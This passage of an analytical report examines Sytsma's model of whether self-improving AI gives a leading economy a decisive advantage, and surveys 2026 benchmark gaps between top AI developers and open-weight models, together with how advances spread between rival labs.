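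The term a × T makes the technology gap shrink or grow by itself. When a is −0.15, the gap halves in 4.6 years, because the follower learns faster than the leader can use its technology to get further ahead. When a is +0.5, the gap doubles in 1.4 years. Since T is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, doubling T squares that ratio. If the leader's technology started out twice as good as the follower's, it would be four times as good after 1.4 years and 16 times as good after 2.8.

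Sytsma tries values of a from −0.30 to +0.50. The negative values are based on studies of how quickly the benefits of research fade, which usually assume about 15% a year. There is no historical precedent for the positive values, so Sytsma builds the highest one from assumptions:

1. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year.
2. Automated research makes this four times as fast. The extra growth is three times the old rate, or 4.2.
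3. Only half of software progress improves the economy's technology in general, which leaves 2.1.
4. Three-quarters of that advantage leaks to the follower, which leaves about 0.53. Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5.

The last step depends on an assumption about premise 5, that three-quarters of the advantage would leak. If nine-tenths leaked, the highest value would be about 0.2. Nobody has measured how much would leak from an automated laboratory.

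Sytsma also seems to apply the calculated growth rate to the wrong quantity. The four steps calculate how fast the ratio between leader and follower would grow, which implies that the ratio grows by a constant percentage each year. The model applies this rate to T, the logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio grows faster and faster. Suppose the leader starts out 1.65 times as good as the follower and the other terms are zero. With constant percentage growth, the leader would be about 20 times as good after five years and 245 times as good after ten. In the model, it is about 440 times as good after five years, and after ten the ratio is a 33-digit number. An accelerating loop could produce growth that speeds up like this for a while, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it.

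### Four examples and 4,000 simulations

Sytsma illustrates the model with four examples, each starting with the same six-month head start:

| Example | a | Effect of a alone on the technology gap | Result over 20 years |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | Halves in 2.8 years | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | Halves in 4.6 years | The leader stays moderately ahead |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | Halves in 3.5 years | The gap becomes very large |
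| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | Doubles in 6.9 years | The gap becomes very large |

In the flywheel example, the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly. It learns from using AI, what it learns leads it to use more AI, and this loop widens its lead faster than the leaks narrow it. While hardware is plentiful, this happens if b × c is larger than d times the rate at which the technology gap closes. In the example, the first product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

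If chips are scarce, a richer leader can spend its extra income on more of them, run more AI, learn more and become even richer. The shortage therefore slows the leader at first but can later protect it, because the follower can't afford to build as many.

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of between 3 and 24 months, after which its initial advantages faded. In half of the simulations, investment responded quickly when an economy became more productive, and in the other half it responded slowly. The table gives the percentage of simulations with each result:

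| Head start | Investment | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen, but income lead is under 100-fold after 20 years | Income lead reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
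| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The gap tends to widen in about 80% of the simulations. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages, though many of the leads are small. In the simulations that don't reach a 100-fold gap, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but hardly changes how often the follower catches up, because catching up depends on the strength of the feedback.

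These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for a, so none of them is a probability. Sytsma made every value between −0.30 and +0.50 equally likely, so a is positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, and in this model any positive value makes the gap widen. If the range had been −0.50 to +0.30, a would have been positive in only about three-eighths.

The income lead reached 100-fold in 2,024 simulations. In 1,942 of them (96%), a was positive, which Sytsma classes as an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware caused the lead in 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone caused it in two. The simulations with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach that lead, and the others usually took longer.

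Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. It is sufficient only because the model defines an explosion as a positive a, which means that self-improvement widens the leader's advantage faster than diffusion narrows it. That definition already assumes most of premise 5. If both economies had self-improving AI and the follower copied quickly, both could accelerate while a stayed negative. The finding that an explosion is not necessary is more informative, since it shows how a leader could pull away through investment and experience alone. But only about 5% of the simulations without an explosion ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with nearly 80% of those with one. Sytsma had no data on how much the leader would learn from using AI, or how much more AI it would then use, and tried values from 0 to 1 for each.

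The simulations also suggest that a follower has little time to respond. Sytsma reran the 2,024 cases from the point where the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and had the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and other supplies. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. These restrictions lowered a by only 0.06, which is too little to turn most of the positive values negative. Restrictions that slowed the leader's research more, or a follower that got better at copying, could have a much larger effect.

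Sytsma lists several other limits of the model. In the model, AI can replace human labour perfectly and always does what its owners want. The two economies don't trade goods or form alliances, which leaves out the sales that Forethought expects to spread the leader's technology. The strength of each feedback stays the same for 20 years, so technology never approaches a ceiling and copying never gets easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if larger gaps made followers catch up faster, a gap that grows forever in the model would instead level off, though possibly at a very large size.

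## How far apart the leading AI developers are

On public tests, the gaps between the top three laboratories didn't widen during 2026, even though AI took on much more of AI research that year. They should have widened if self-improving AI lets a leader pull away. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have fallen slightly further behind since 2025 on one index, but they caught up a good deal during the summer of 2026 on another.

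### The gaps in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A Google DeepMind table shows that in late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 59 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 then took second. That put the three companies' best models within about six points of one another.

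The top three developers are only weeks apart. Anthropic led on 1 September, and OpenAI tied it eight days later, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Google rose from tenth place in early September to first eight weeks later, although Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) had reported in early September that many insiders doubted the company could catch up.

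Meta belongs to the next group. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 in November, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. It also scored below Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September and scores 49 on the same version of the index. Meta was therefore more than two months behind Anthropic, unless its stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, does much better.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and how far they trail the best closed models depends on the skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. Newer estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, and about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

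The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average would be six months. That is close to what the eight-point gap implies, since the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year and would need about seven months to gain eight. The lag is also longer on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models eight to ten months behind on these private tests and four to six months behind on public ones, which their developers can train for more easily.

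### Whether the gaps have grown

The Intelligence Index can't be used to measure the trend over several years, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind Fable 5.1. On the version used in November, the same two models were 12 points apart, because Muse Spark 1.3 had dropped to 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. GPT-6 Astra, which had tied with Fable 5.1, was now eight points ahead of it. Measured on a single version, Meta fell about nine points further behind that autumn. Comparing the gaps published in September and November would give 16.

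Epoch's index avoids this problem. These are its scores for leading models on three dates:

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 154.2 | 159.4 |
| Google | 146.7 | 153.5 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 144.7 | 149.9 | 156.2 |
| Leading open-weight model | 145.8 | 146.5 | 151.6 |
| OpenAI's lead over Anthropic | 5.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's lead over the open-weight model | 4.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

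OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank while both companies were handing more of their research to AI, and by June Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, two points above OpenAI's best. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since Epoch's range for OpenAI's April model is 156 to 167.

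Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of three months, or about seven points, between January 2023 and October 2025. In 2026 the lag was four months, or eight points. A runaway lead would also widen the gap, but this increase is small, and the 90% confidence interval for the eight-point figure is 7 to 11 points. If doubling the training compute adds 4.5 points, the closed models' advantage grew from the equivalent of 2.9 times as much compute to 3.4 times.

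Other evidence from 2026, however, suggests that open-weight models are catching up. In mid-June, the best of them scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index, 16 points behind Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 then reached 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). By late July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and in early September GLM-5.3 was six behind. Artificial Analysis revised its index in August but reports that this moved most scores by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

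AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a shrinking gap in cybersecurity. It put the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas earlier open models were six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can matter a lot in a field where the best models have just improved sharply.

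Most of these estimates look backward, measuring how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is the time lead discussed so far. Nobody can measure that lead until the follower reaches the leader's current level. If a leader doubled its capability overnight, the backward-looking lag would stay the same that day, because the follower would still match the same old model. The lag would grow only as the follower took longer than usual to catch up. A gap measured in points would show the jump immediately.

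### The same discovery at two companies

Scientific results are another way to compare the leaders. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic posted its own refutation, described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and dated its model's discovery of the central algorithm to 16 October. On 23 November, the two companies each released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

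These coincidences are good evidence that neither company was far ahead at this kind of mathematics. They are also informative because the Anthropic model that refuted the hypothesis was internal, and public rankings don't cover internal models. Anthropic can't have taken the algorithm from OpenAI's announcement, because its own model had found it ten days earlier.

The matching results don't show that the two companies are level. If one company's AI could solve a problem in an hour and the other's needed a week, both could announce a proof on the same day. Either company could also have held back a finished proof until its rival was about to publish. People also notice matching results more readily than problems only one company has solved. Computers can check both kinds of proof, so the results are little evidence of which company's AI is better at choosing what to research, or at improving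 its successor.

### How advances reach rivals

AI developers still learn from one another in several ways, most openly through publication. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons before it answers, in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI showed that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gives a very rough guess of ten times as many for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which richer laboratories could then study. Epoch therefore doubts that publication helps followers much more than leaders.

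**Training on a rival's outputs** favours followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass many of the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 on to other models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch guesses that this kind of training can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. The follower would probably still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leader across many kinds of task.

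**Hiring** brings in knowledge that companies don't publish. Meta hired heavily in 2025, and its score on the Intelligence Index rose from 43 in April 2026 to 54 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Meta also has a very large number of chips, so it is hard to tell how much the new staff contributed. Good researchers also move towards the leading companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

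In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets to benefit companies in China. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the systems that run them. They would have helped a rival build a data centre, but they didn't contain a finished AI that could take over the rival's research.

**Shared suppliers** spread hardware improvements. NVIDIA sells chips to most of the leading developers, and in October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic, a direct competitor, with up to a million of its own AI chips. If Google used AI to design a better chip, Anthropic might benefit within about one chip generation. None of these cases shows how much of a lead passes to followers; Sytsma's model simply assumes that three-quarters does.

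### What holds followers back

The largest obstacle is the unequal supply of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Those two still used much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently had a lot to work out themselves despite what they could copy. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

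While humans have done the research, developers with ten times as many chips as their rivals have kept a fairly constant lead. Epoch suspects that the lead has been steady because the ratio of chips has been too. Automated research could change this. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many chips would make a fully automated loop about four times as fast. If two developers were level today but differed this much in chips, a gap between them would open and grow, even if neither was accelerating. Epoch expects that frontier companies may widen their lead in the next few years by running more AI researchers than their rivals can.

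American export controls help preserve the United States' lead over China in chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap may be widening. Chinese companies can get around some of the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and China may eventually make enough advanced chips of its own. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about what happens later.

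Developers have also started to hold back more of what they know, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, including ones that look like attempts to train a rival on its answers. Learning from a leader's products helps followers most, but the leader can prevent it by not selling them.

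### What public scores can miss

A company could be much further ahead than its public releases suggest. Anthropic had three unreleased models by October, and a developer with a powerful research AI might prefer to use it privately. Public rankings also depend on release dates. Google dropped to tenth place while its delayed flagship model was still in testing, and its jump to first must have taken much longer than eight weeks to prepare.

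Even so, a large difference in speed would be difficult to hide for long. If two developers started level and one improved at the frontier's usual 14 points a year while the other improved twice as fast, they would be 14 points apart after a year. That is nearly twice the recent gap between closed and open-weight models, and no gap close to that size has appeared among the top three developers. If one developer were only 20% faster, the gap after a year would be about three points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from measurement error.

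The loop may still be too weak to produce a large difference. It could also be working at several companies at once, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have strong AI to use in their own research. The effect would then be more likely to show in the gap between these companies and developers with weaker AI or fewer chips, but the two indexes disagree about whether that gap is growing.

Of the leading developers, Anthropic has the best evidence that AI is speeding up its research. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it went from five points behind OpenAI on Epoch's index to two ahead. Self-improvement could explain this, but so could ordinary catching up. An advantage in speed that came from catching up should fade now that Anthropic is in front, while one that came from self-improvement need not. OpenAI drew level in September and Google took the lead in October, as catching up would predict,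 but Fable 5.2 put Anthropic ahead again within two weeks.
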